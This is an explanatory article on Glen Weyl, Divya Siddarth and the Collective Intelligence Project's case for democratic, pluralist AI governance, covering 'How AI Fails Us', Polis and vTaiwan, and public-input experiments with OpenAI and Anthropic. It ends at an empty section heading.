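# Glen Weyl, Divya Siddarth and the Collective Intelligence Project on democratic AI

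## Weyl, Siddarth and the pluralist movement before "How AI Fails Us"

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, and Divya Siddarth, a political economist and technologist, argue that the public, not only the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), should help decide what it is for and how it behaves. In December 2021 they and five co-authors published "How AI Fails Us", which criticized the aims of the leading AI laboratories. Siddarth then co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that worked with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023 to bring public input into decisions about AI. There is little evidence that Weyl took a direct part in that work, so their records should be considered separately even where their ideas overlap.

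Much of the dispute concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) quotes OpenAI's mission statement, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, which leaves open whose goals those are. Weyl and Siddarth approach that question as pluralists. Plurality, in their sense, is the view that technology should help diverse groups cooperate across their differences. An early source of the word is a verse that the civic hacker Audrey Tang wrote in 2016 as a job description on becoming Taiwan's digital minister. Tang answers talk of a coming "singularity", the moment when machine intelligence surpasses humanity, with the last line, "The Plurality is here" (reprinted in Plurality's *The Life of a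 Digital Democracy*).

### Weyl, RadicalxChange and the case against technocracy

Weyl received a doctorate in economics from Princeton in 2008 and, according to the World Economic Forum, went on to Harvard's Society of Fellows and an assistant professorship at Chicago. Mehta notes in *Glen Weyl on the Epistemology of Economics* that Weyl advised Microsoft's chief technology officer on technology, geopolitics and macroeconomics. Weyl now leads a research group at the company, the Microsoft Plural Technology Collaboratory. *Radical Markets* (2018), Weyl's book with the legal scholar Eric Posner, helped to launch RadicalxChange, a movement and later a foundation for new voting, funding and data institutions. In a talk at the University of Oxford, Weyl outlined one proposal, for bodies similar to trade unions that would bargain for people over the use of their data.

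Weyl discussed quadratic voting with Wiblin and Harris (2019) in *Glen Weyl on radical institutional reforms*. Each voter gets a budget of credits, and n votes on the same issue use n squared credits. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on a single issue or five votes on each of four. Voters can show how strongly they care, but each further vote on an issue uses more credits than the last.

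Weyl soon saw a flaw in this style of design. The notes to a later talk, RadicalxChange Replayed's *RadicalxChange 2.0*, describe the central mistake of *Radical Markets* as "assuming an atomized individual identity", when people's identities are social. Weyl (2019) criticized his own approach more fully that August in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, which defines technocracy as the view that most policy should be left to experts whose training in formal methods equips them to "optimize" social outcomes. Such experts let the public judge the final results but otherwise accept its input only in forms they have designed, such as likes, bets and votes.

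Weyl argues that a formal model is useful because it leaves most of the world out, but its designers cannot know in advance which omissions will matter. Because the designers come from a narrow social class, they tend to miss the same things. People outside that class often notice problems first, but they do not describe them in the model's terms. If the public can speak only once results are in, nobody corrects the design until it has done damage. Weyl's examples include the planned city of Brasília, the rapid privatization of Eastern European economies, and modern auctions for radio spectrum, in which bidders who understood the complex rules, some of them friends of the designers, could profit from that complexity.

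Weyl wants designers to keep using mathematics but trade some optimality for "fidelity", meaning how much of the relevant world a system takes into account, and "legibility", meaning how well outsiders can understand, criticize and rework it. He criticizes AI alignment research on the same grounds, comparing it to asking how to make sure that a brilliant dictator serves the public. Most democrats would refuse the dictator, and Weyl likewise thinks the first task is to build institutions that stop any small group, or any small number of AI systems, from holding extremely disproportionate power.

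The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* that "technocracy", like "elitism", is a label nobody defends, and that it can stand in for something many people do defend, evidence-based policy. Weyl began his answer, *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, with concessions. Alexander's complaint has some force, since Weyl picked cases that failed and mentioned the "few great successes" of expert rule only in passing. Weyl's narrower point, that experts should have to explain their designs to the people who live with them, does not depend on those cases.

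In March 2020 Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier made the same objection to AI as a whole. WIRED's *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, which Lanier's website dates to March 15, starts from the common fear that China will win an AI race because it can collect data without the West's privacy limits. Lanier and Weyl reject the view of AI behind that fear, arguing that "AI" is less a set of algorithms than a belief that systems designed by a small technical elite can and should become independent of people and replace them. A country could therefore use the same algorithms without accepting that goal. Siddarth was not an author of either essay.

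### Siddarth and the first joint work

Siddarth studied AI at Stanford, spent time at Microsoft Research in India and then worked on AI governance in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, as she told Fast Forward in *Divya Siddarth is shaping AI with global input*. A Virginia Tech biography also lists her at RadicalxChange. According to the Journal of Democracy, she has since left Microsoft. She directs CIP and began a doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute in October 2024.

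Siddarth and Weyl had two institutions in common, and by April 2020 they had also co-written, with others, *Roadmap to Pandemic Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Safra Center. Siddarth also wrote a pandemic paper on contact tracing, *Outpacing the Virus*, with Hart and other colleagues. Harvard's catalogue names only seven of its authors, and Weyl is not one of them. Siddarth and Weyl set out shared ideas about how to govern digital technology in the World Economic Forum's *The case for the digital commons*, dated June 2, 2021, six months before "How AI Fails Us".

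In that article Siddarth and Weyl argue that neither private platforms nor state-run systems have combined democratic accountability with widely shared opportunity. They propose treating parts of the digital world as a commons, a resource that its users govern together, with internet protocols and Wikipedia as models. Candidates include identity and payment standards, shared data and computing power, and large machine learning models trained on openly licensed data. Companies would help pay for these systems without controlling them, and governments would regulate private platforms and fund alternatives that don't depend on venture capital. The proposal is brief, and Siddarth and Weyl say little about who would settle disputes among a commons' users. As evidence they cite Taiwan, where a community of civic hackers called g0v (pronounced "gov zero") had helped build shared networks for air-quality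 data and, later, tools for the pandemic.

### How Polis works

Siddarth had already written about Taiwan alone, in a RadicalxChange paper that prominently features Polis, an online tool first developed in 2012 for collecting opinions from large groups and finding agreement among them. Its developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, describe the method in *Polis* (2021).

An organizer posts a question and usually a few opening statements. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone, which removes much of the opportunity for abuse. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, entering +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and leaves out people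 who have voted fewer than seven times. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then compresses the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together. A clustering algorithm divides the people on the map into two to five opinion groups.

Polis next scores every statement for agreement across the groups. Within each group, it estimates the share who agree as (A + 1) / (N + 2), where A is the number who agreed and N is the number who voted on the statement. The added 1 and 2 keep a few early votes from producing an extreme estimate, and they give a group with no votes yet an estimate of one half. The statement's score is the product of all the groups' estimates.

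With two groups, and ignoring the small correction, a statement supported by 90% of one group and 20% of the other scores 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. A statement with 70% and 65% support scores 0.70 × 0.65, or about 0.46. If the first group is four times the size of the second, a simple count of supporters would instead rank the first statement higher, with 76% support overall against 69%. Multiplication serves the pluralist aim of stopping a large group from outvoting a small one.

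It also makes the result depend on how many groups the software finds, and that number is not very stable. A statement with 70% support in every group scores 0.49 with two groups and about 0.17 with five. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected the records of 119 Polis conversations and recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, whereas the software builds on its own earlier results. The number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations where the comparison was possible. Gelauff claims that the published numbers are not the only reasonable reading of the votes, but not that the new ones are better.

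Which statements Polis shows people also matters. It gives priority to statements that are new, separate the groups or attract agreement. Gelauff calculates that a statement with ten agreements and no disagreements has 121 times the priority of one with ten disagreements and no agreements, if the two separate the groups equally well. Popular statements therefore get more chances to gain further agreement.

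Siddarth describes Polis more warmly in *Taiwan*. She writes that it lets participants set the agenda in real time, unlike a "technocratic, survey-like mechanism". Gelauff's data support part of this. In the median conversation, the organizers had written only about 18% of the final statements before voting began. But in roughly half of the conversations whose settings are known, a moderator had to approve each new statement before other participants could see it. Weyl's 2019 essay suggests two further doubts. Agree, disagree and pass are the kind of narrow input that Weyl faulted technocrats for accepting, and few participants could explain how the map is made. Polis partly answers the first doubt by letting people write the statements in their own words. For the second, it relies on open code, open data and a picture of the results.

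### The Uber consultation in Taiwan

Polis had its first national test in Taiwan. In March 2014, students of the Sunflower Movement occupied the legislature for three weeks to protest an opaque trade deal with China. The government afterwards asked the g0v community for a way to consult the public at scale. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* describes the result as a process that combines online consultation with meetings between citizens and officials. Its first subject was Uber, whose drivers often had no taxi license.

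Voting opened in July 2015 and lasted a month. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes. The organizers had invited taxi and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook to reach a wider public. Small and colleagues report that 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained after moderation and the removal of people who had cast too few votes. The participants fell into two groups, one for Uber and one against, but both agreed that passenger safety came first, that drivers should carry liability insurance, and that the government should use Uber's arrival to improve ordinary taxis. Polis did not yet favor popular statements when choosing which to show, so that bias cannot explain the agreement.

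Moats and Tseng doubt that there were really two camps. Polis sorted voters into four groups on the first day, three on the second and two by the third, and many statements drew support from both of the final groups. The opening question, whether UberX had to obey the same laws as taxi companies, could be answered yes or no, and a moderator deleted or rewrote statements that were long or made several points. Moats and Tseng's own map, as they acknowledge, uses only positive votes, so it may understate the division. Their criticism applies more to the story of two hostile camps coming together than to the points of agreement, which would still hold if the participants were divided into more groups.

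The consultation led the transport ministry to revise several regulations, according to Moats and Tseng. Tang summarized the demands on Uber as paying taxes, displaying registration and proving insurance. In Tang's account, the ratified terms allowed private cars to take passengers through an app without being painted yellow, but reserved street pick-ups for yellow taxis. The terms also backed similar platforms run by cooperatives in poorly served areas, though the participants could not agree on how the government should support them.

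The conflict with Uber continued after the 2015 agreement. In December 2016 the cabinet moved to raise the maximum fine from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, which Uber called "a rushed decision, taken without consultation" (quoted in Fortune, 2016). In a later dispute over rental-car rules, Uber complained in *Service Continues* that the ministry had again shut out the company, its drivers and its customers. Tang later described a settlement in which Uber operates as a registered taxi fleet and never charges less than the metered fare, while taxis no longer have to be yellow and may charge more at busy times. Much of the 2015 agreement is recognizable in that outcome, as is the pressure of the fines, but there is no evidence of how much each contributed.

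Siddarth was enthusiastic about the wider program. Her paper is undated but refers to Taiwan's January 2020 election as this year's. She reports in it that 80% of the cases discussed through the process led to "decisive government action", but doesn't list the cases or say what counts as decisive. She also reports that almost half the country had taken part, but that figure combines vTaiwan with Join, a government petition site, and counts visitors. The Computational Democracy Project says that over 200,000 people took part in vTaiwan itself. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* found that the process favored educated and technically confident people, and that the government could refuse to put an issue through it. When vTaiwan took up the regulation of AI in December 2024, only 104 people voted online and 44 came to a workshop, according to *Bridging Voting and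 Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025).

Siddarth concluded that Taiwan's success depended not only on the software but also on universal broadband and health care, political will in both main parties, and years of work by g0v's activists to build trusted ways of deliberating. An AI company would not gain these other conditions by adopting Polis.

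## "How AI Fails Us", December 2021

Siddarth says the paper began as a conversation with Weyl. It came out through Harvard on December 1, 2021, with five more authors: the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political theorist Danielle Allen, the AI scholar Kate Crawford, the sociologist James Evans and the computer scientist Michael Jordan. Siddarth is listed first and Weyl last. The seven do not say who wrote which part, though their references give some hints. The passage on central planning cites Weyl's essay on technocracy, the passage on Taiwan cites Siddarth's paper, and much of the economic evidence comes from Acemoglu's work with the economist Pascual Restrepo.

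Siddarth and colleagues write that they "disagree on many things" and prefer different research programs, so neither Siddarth nor Weyl necessarily holds every view in the paper. They also disclose that Microsoft, a funder of OpenAI, employed some of them. The title page lists Siddarth, Weyl and Crawford as affiliated with Microsoft.

### The case against "actually existing AI"

"How AI Fails Us" criticizes what it calls "actually existing AI", meaning AI as OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's research lab were pursuing it. The phrase is modeled on "actually existing socialism", a term for socialism as states practiced it rather than as theorists imagined it. The paper does not target AGI because many of its authors consider AGI too poorly defined to oppose, and opposing it might make it look like a meaningful goal. The paper objects to using neural networks and other tools to exceed human abilities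 as fast as possible, but not to the tools themselves.

"How AI Fails Us" finds three commitments in the labs' work. Human competition means measuring progress against people, with the aim of surpassing them. Autonomy means treating a machine's independence from human input and oversight as a sign of its intelligence. Centralization means that a small group of engineers directs the money and makes the decisions. The paper treats centralization as a result of the other two rather than a goal. If a lab gets credit for what its machine does alone, it has reason to put as many resources as possible into the machine and involve as few people as possible. The description fits some labs better than others. The paper concedes that DeepMind often avoided comparisons with people, and it praises AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

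"How AI Fails Us" argues against human competition as a goal for AI because parity with people is a poor target. Video conferencing, for example, is useful because it extends what people can do, not because it imitates them. A lab that sets out to automate "economically valuable" work takes today's economy as fixed, although programming, now highly paid, would have meant nothing to most earlier generations. A machine can also pass a test of human likeness if the people in the test start to behave more like machines.

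The economic reasoning is in the paper's seventh footnote, which borrows the idea of the "uncanny valley". People tend to like humanlike figures more as the figures become more realistic, until they are almost lifelike and suddenly seem unpleasant. Siddarth and colleagues suggest that the benefits of automation dip similarly when machines are about as good as people.

Suppose a firm pays a worker 20 an hour, and the worker could earn only 15 elsewhere. Such gaps arise in imperfect labor markets, for instance when some employers pay extra to keep their staff motivated. A machine that does the job for 19 saves the firm 1 but costs the worker 5, leaving the two together 4 worse off. A machine that does it for 5 saves the firm 15, leaving them 10 better off together. The firm will buy any machine that costs less than 20, but the combined result is positive only if the machine costs less than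 15. Once the worker has been replaced, further falls in the machine's cost increase the firm's savings without adding to the worker's loss.

"How AI Fails Us" concludes that trying to surpass people "focuses attention on precisely the least productive direction for research". That goes further than the example supports. A lab that wants to surpass people plans to go beyond a machine that costs 19, and if the cost soon falls to 5, the gains outweigh the loss. The conclusion holds if progress stalls near human level, or if the many jobs at which machines are only slightly cheaper than people outweigh the few at which they are far cheaper. Even at 5, the worker stays worse off unless someone shares the gain. The paper supports redistribution but argues that promises of it aren't credible while AI developers do little to share power over their own systems.

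"How AI Fails Us" cites Acemoglu and Restrepo as evidence that automation has already hurt workers. They separate two effects of technology on the share of national income that goes to workers. Displacement lowers that share when machines take over tasks, and reinstatement raises it when technology creates new tasks for people. The two effects roughly balanced in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but then displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed. Acemoglu and Restrepo also attribute 50% to 70% of the rise in wage inequality to automation. However, the paper acknowledges that the machines mostly did not use modern AI, and the study it gives as an example of a "growing economic consensus" is by one of its own authors.

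### Autonomy, alignment and central planning

Siddarth and colleagues argue next that intelligence is social. Anatomically modern humans made slow technical progress where they lacked institutions for communicating and remembering things together. A single mind or machine can also compute only so much. The paper cites a calculation that fully describing one student's preferences over a semester's course schedules would take more space than all the world's computers have. A system that can consult others should therefore do better than one that works alone.

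"How AI Fails Us" criticizes alignment research. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for it. A social network that maximizes clicks, for example, may end up promoting outrage that its users don't value. Alignment researchers worry that a much more powerful system will do the same with a badly specified goal. The paper argues that this danger is greatest when a system pursues an ambitious goal independently and with few limits, which is the kind of system the leading labs want to build. It favors limited systems that people can keep correcting.

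"How AI Fails Us" gives some credit to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposed that machines should remain uncertain about their goals and check them with people. The paper points out that such a machine is less autonomous. If people are also unsure of their goals and learn from one another, research like Russell's starts to resemble the paper's own program.

An alignment researcher could accept all of this and still have work to do, because companies may build autonomous systems despite the criticism. Scott Alexander made a related objection to a separate article by Acemoglu, which cited AI's present harms as a reason to stop worrying about superintelligence. In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Alexander compares this to dismissing future climate disasters because climate change is already causing hurricanes. The objection applies less to "How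 AI Fails Us", which traces present and future dangers to the same cause. But the paper's remedy depends on labs giving up a goal they have strong reasons to keep.

The objection to centralization is the one closest to Weyl's earlier writing. According to "How AI Fails Us", Microsoft invested $1 billion through OpenAI in a single year to develop the language model GPT-3, with a staff of about 150. That is nearly $7 million per person. The paper says this is roughly the ratio of Soviet investment in 1975 to the staff of Gosplan, the state planning agency, but cites no source for the comparison. It then rewrites OpenAI's mission statement as a promise that "universal central planning" will benefit humanity.

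The ratio is a weak part of the case because Gosplan planned investment for a whole economy, while OpenAI was developing a product that people could decline to use. The argument about knowledge is stronger. Soviet planners could not see or act on all the details needed to carry out their plans, so many decisions were made elsewhere. "How AI Fails Us" predicts that AI engineers will have the same trouble and will optimize for narrow criteria that reflect their own values. A language model absorbs some local knowledge because it learns from the writing of a very large number of people, but those people have no say in what it is for.

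### Digital plurality

Siddarth and colleagues decline to name a single correct alternative, because doing so would repeat the mistake they criticize. They use "digital plurality" to describe a mixture of approaches with three commitments. Complementarity means technology should work with people and institutions instead of replacing them. Participation means people should help set a system's goals as well as achieve them. Mutualism means varied, decentralized projects should build on one another.

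"How AI Fails Us" presents this as an old tradition. In the 1960s the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider funded research on "man-computer symbiosis", including the project that became the internet. Douglas Engelbart, one of the tradition's main figures, founded a laboratory to rival early AI research and in 1968 demonstrated windows, the mouse and other elements of personal computing. This history shows that technology that complements people can be very successful, but not that it needs less AI. eBird, a bird-watching project the paper praises, collects records through an app that uses deep learning.

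The paper sorts existing work into three lanes:

- Work on ethics, safety, governance and redistribution mostly accepts that autonomous systems are coming and tries to limit the harm.
- A middle group drops either competition or autonomy but keeps the other. It includes AlphaFold, legal trusts that manage people's data, and Copilot, a programming assistant based on OpenAI's work.
- The projects that break with the dominant program altogether include Wikipedia, citizen science and Taiwan's online consultations.

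"How AI Fails Us" calls much of the work on ethics and safety "crucial" for as long as the dominant program remains powerful, and values it for exposing that program's flaws. But it argues that such work can't fix those flaws, any more than a more diverse aristocracy could have made the Old Regime in France just. It warns that the work "may be inadvertently harmful" where it helps to legitimate the dominant program or makes it look ethical. The paper gives no test for when this has happened, but its definition of participation suggests asking whether outsiders can change a system's goals or only help a lab reach them. The warning is relevant to Siddarth's later career, because CIP went on to work with OpenAI, one of the labs the paper criticized.

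The recommendations follow the three commitments. Developers should give up automating human labor as a goal, and someone should study how new technologies have affected labor markets after their release. People who supply data and labor should receive recognition and payment. When data come from a particular community, its members should have a collective say over the resulting model and share in any profits. Companies should also measure how their technology affects the distribution of wealth and political power, and report the results alongside their environmental and social records. "How AI Fails Us" doesn't specify who would enforce these measures or what they would cost.

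### Critics of the wider argument

Most of the published criticism concerns the broader case for steering technology toward helping workers, and especially *Power and Progress*, the 2023 book by Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson. That criticism applies to the 2021 paper only where it makes the same arguments, and the paper's seven authors do not appear to have responded jointly.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Do we want less automation?*, argue that automation and augmentation are not opposites, because automating some tasks can augment workers elsewhere. AlphaFold supports their argument. It automates the prediction of protein structures, and *How AI Fails Us* praises it for helping medical researchers. If the same system can replace one person's effort and extend another's, a funder cannot easily tell in advance which projects to support.

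In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans admires the book's treatment of power and persuasion but argues that its views on AI are wrong. Noah Smith, in *Book review*, is also unconvinced that innovation needs to be steered away from automation. By contrast, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that workers lose bargaining power as machines become better substitutes for them, and that technologists, executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to automate. His position is milder than the 2021 paper's, because he still expects large benefits from both kinds of AI.

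ITIF, a technology think tank, goes furthest in defending automation. Its *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) responds to a newer proposal for AI that collaborates with workers, and insists on judging technology by its effect on society, not on one firm or worker. Footnote 7 already meets that standard because it counts the firm's gain along with the worker's loss, and the total still falls when the machine costs 19. The disagreement is over how common such cases are, which neither side's general argument can settle.

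### The claims and the evidence of 2026

Siddarth and colleagues wrote that the dominant path "consistently fails to deliver on its promise of prosperity" and called its vision of AI theoretically unpersuasive and "even implausible". Later progress counts against the second judgment. By December 2026 AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved mathematical theorems that had been open for decades. The leading general-purpose models came from the kind of concentrated program that the authors considered unproductive. These models did learn from what many people had written, as a social view of intelligence would suggest, but the authors expected much less from using that writing in this way.

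The evidence on productivity is mixed. According to the paper, growth in output per hour had halved after the mid-1970s and halved again from the late 1990s. That slump has ended, at least in the United States, where growth is now respectable but shows no sign of a boom. Quartz (2026) reports that productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, the same as the average since 1947. It also rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

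AI may not have contributed much to these gains. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes them largely to older kinds of automation, cost control and capital spending. If Daco is right, the AI labs had yet to deliver much prosperity by mid-2026. His explanation also counts against the paper's expectation that a focus on automation would hold productivity back.

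The claim that workers would get a shrinking share has held up better. Labor's share of US nonfarm business income was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it reached 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, reports a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, so the two figures do not show a three-point drop in one quarter. Meanwhile, corporate profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP, and Daco told Roytburg that pay was flat or slightly down after inflation.

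It is unclear whether AI caused the decline in labor's share of income. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), and most of it came before ChatGPT. Economists disagree about how much is due to automation, workers' weaker bargaining power or changes in how businesses record income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). *How AI Fails Us* names automation as the main cause. The recent figures are consistent with that, but they would look much the same if bargaining power mattered more.

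"How AI Fails Us" was right that AI would absorb far more capital. It presented $1 billion in a year as perhaps the most extreme case. By summer 2026, net US imports of the large computers used for AI were running at $450 billion a year, up from about $50 billion through 2023, according to data that Roytburg cites. (Imported machines add nothing directly to GDP, because the statistics count them as investment and then subtract them as imports, which helps explain why growth has been modest during an investment boom.) Daco says AI has so far brought greater concentration. These figures measure money, but the paper was at least as concerned with who makes the decisions.

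Concentration may also ease. Large firms captured the early gains from the internet in the 1990s, but cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages rose. Daco sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same timetable. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, thinks AI could make workers more productive and help lower- and middle-income workers most, which would contradict the forecast in "How AI Fails Us".

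The paper's claim that digital plurality would serve people better is even harder to test. Siddarth and colleagues admitted they had no empirical measure of the combined value of the projects they recommended, and blamed this partly on research programs that don't try to measure it. Economic statistics record only what happened under the investments companies chose, so they cannot show how workers would have fared if the same money had gone into technology designed to complement them.

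## The Collective Intelligence Project and public input at the AI labs, 2022 to 2023

"How AI Fails Us" asked the leading labs to give up their central goal. Within two years Siddarth was working with OpenAI and Anthropic through CIP. She had already described CIP's aims at a 2022 conference on democracy, in *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*. CIP launched publicly in February 2023, when Siddarth, the former DeepMind engineer Saffron Huang and Jasmine Wang published a whitepaper. Later accounts, including Andresen (2023), *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, on OpenAI's forum, name only Siddarth and Huang as founders.

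Weyl's formal tie to the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), if there is one, is loose. CIP lists Siddarth and Huang as co-founders and Tang as a senior research fellow, but gives Weyl no staff post. A third-party directory calls him an affiliate, along with Acemoglu and Allen. That could mean only that he sits on CIP's community council, a group of "allies and fellow travelers". CIP announced a team of Siddarth, Huang, Tang, Kinney Zalesne and Tantum Collins for its first projects with the labs, and Weyl was not on it. He is thanked in the reports on both projects, but only in a list of people that also includes Tang and Allen.

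Weyl's influence on the ideas is clearer. In the 2022 talk Siddarth reused the phrase "actually existing AI", repeated the argument that intelligence is social, and credited "Glen and others" with emphasizing pluralism. Alignment researchers commonly worry that nobody knows what human values are. Siddarth answered that societies already deal with conflicts over values through laws, contracts, elections and markets, without finding a single "utility function for humanity". But a public process for designing a kidney-matching algorithm had taken ten years, and she didn't think every decision about AI could be made that slowly.

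### The trilemma

In its whitepaper, the Collective Intelligence Project argues that people who think about powerful technologies tend to assume they must give up one of three things: progress in what the technology can do, participation by the public, or safety from disproportionate risks. It calls this the "transformative technology trilemma" and describes a failure that follows from each choice:

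- Capitalist acceleration gives up safety. Investors fund whatever grows, and the public takes part mainly as consumers. A startup might use gene editing to alter pathogens, for example, with little oversight.
- Authoritarian technocracy gives up participation. A few companies or states control the technology because others supposedly can't be trusted with it. CIP's examples include China's response to Covid.
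- Shared stagnation gives up progress. People share power and limit harm, but invest too little in things like nuclear power and new medicines.

CIP proposed two remedies. The first, value elicitation, meant finding out what different groups want and combining their conflicting wishes, with tools such as Polis, quadratic voting and citizens' assemblies. The second was to remake the institutions that build technology. CIP planned to test a "CI corporation", which would cap investors' returns, and suggested that organizations could let the public elect their boards.

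Like the 2021 paper "How AI Fails Us," CIP distrusts central planning and the profit motive, and prefers a variety of institutions to one correct design. It also promised to support Weyl's foundation, RadicalxChange. But the paper objected to the labs' pursuit of autonomous machines that outperform people, whereas in its trilemma CIP doesn't challenge that goal and asks who should steer the technology. CIP also treats technical progress as worth protecting, which makes it much easier to justify working with the labs.

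The trilemma is a weaker claim than its name suggests, because CIP thinks people often assume the trade-offs too quickly and that better institutions could avoid some of them. But it accepts that some will remain, and it gives no example of a powerful technology that has combined all three goals.

### The OpenAI assembly on AI risks

CIP began with the first remedy. Its *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* proposed "alignment assemblies", in which members of the public deliberate or vote on how companies should build AI or how it should behave. Because few organizations control AI development, CIP wanted to take public input directly to the labs and policymakers. CIP's *Alignment Assemblies* lists five such processes for 2023. CIP worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Taiwan's digital ministry and Creative Commons, and surveyed policymakers from the White House's Summit for Democracy.

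The OpenAI assembly ran for two weeks in June 2023, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). CIP recruited 1,000 Americans to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. It asked them what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". They answered using All Our Ideas, an online tool where voters see two statements at a time and choose the one they prefer. Each statement's score depends on how often it wins. Participants could also add statements, and they wrote 44 of the 136 in the final pool, while CIP wrote the rest.

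The highest-scoring statement, with 67, was a participant's view that people should fully understand AI systems, because "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66. A proposal to drop regulations and let AI "run wild" came last. When CIP sorted the statements into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance scored higher on average than any specific risk. Misuse, which included disinformation and help with violence, ranked highest among the risks. Six participants later met OpenAI staff at a roundtable, where one compared ChatGPT to satellite navigation, which had left people less able to find their own way.

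Citizens.is (2023) notes that participants wrote all five top statements and concludes that the public expanded the experts' agenda. That is probably right, but statements added late get fewer votes, so their scores are less reliable and more likely to rank near the top or bottom. The last-placed statement also seems to have come from a participant. The question may have favored regulation because it asked about making AI safe. CIP also removed statements it could not act on, including one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The ranking therefore shows how participants wanted companies and governments to manage AI, assuming its development continues.

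OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant attending the roundtable and responding to the report. It also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. CIP recommended, among other things, that companies test for overreliance, monitor the effects of their products after release and share data on how people use them. In its written reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and listed several programs it already had. CIP had expected the results to inform both evaluations and release criteria, but OpenAI did not commit to any particular test, release rule or deadline, and the participants had no power over its decisions.

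### Collective Constitutional AI: from votes to principles

The experiment with Anthropic went further, because the public's statements were used to train a model. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, starts from a constitution, which is a written list of principles. For each prompt, a model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic uses those choices to train a second model to score responses, then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score well. Anthropic's employees had written Claude's constitution, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic acknowledged in *Collective Constitutional AI*, published in October 2023, that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values.

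*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what CIP and Anthropic did instead. Huang and Siddarth ran the public consultation, and Anthropic's staff trained and tested the models. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and geography. The company did not include race among its categories.

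Pilot participants had often submitted off-topic statements, so the researchers admitted only people with some knowledge of generative AI. They assumed this would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screening went further than that, requiring participants to have both read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month.

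The participants used Polis, the tool from Taiwan's consultations. The researchers started the voting with 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP alone moderated the submissions, removing duplicate, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible statements, and 275 remained. It rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a change to the constitution could not give the model that ability.

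Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups. Each statement's score was the product of the two groups' levels of agreement, and the median score was 0.70. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and kept the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cutoff at 0.723, so a statement with 95% support in one group needed about 76% in the other.

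Researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They merged duplicates partly because participants saw only some of the statements and might have repeated an idea without knowing it. But repetition can also be a sign that an idea matters to people. Anthropic's own constitution used the word "harmless" six times, and Anthropic was not sure that removing the public's duplicates had been the right choice.

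About half of the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, showing all sides of a question and access for people with disabilities. Its principles more often described good behavior than prohibited bad behavior. A company would be unlikely to write some of them, such as choosing the response with "the least jealousy towards humans".

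Huang and colleagues see the high level of agreement as a sign that public input could "transcend partisan divides". However, few people object to an honest or respectful chatbot, and the selection method left out the statements on which the two groups disagreed. One of these put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. CIP had planned for the assembly to consider how models should behave "when values trade off with each other", but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

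### Comparing the two models

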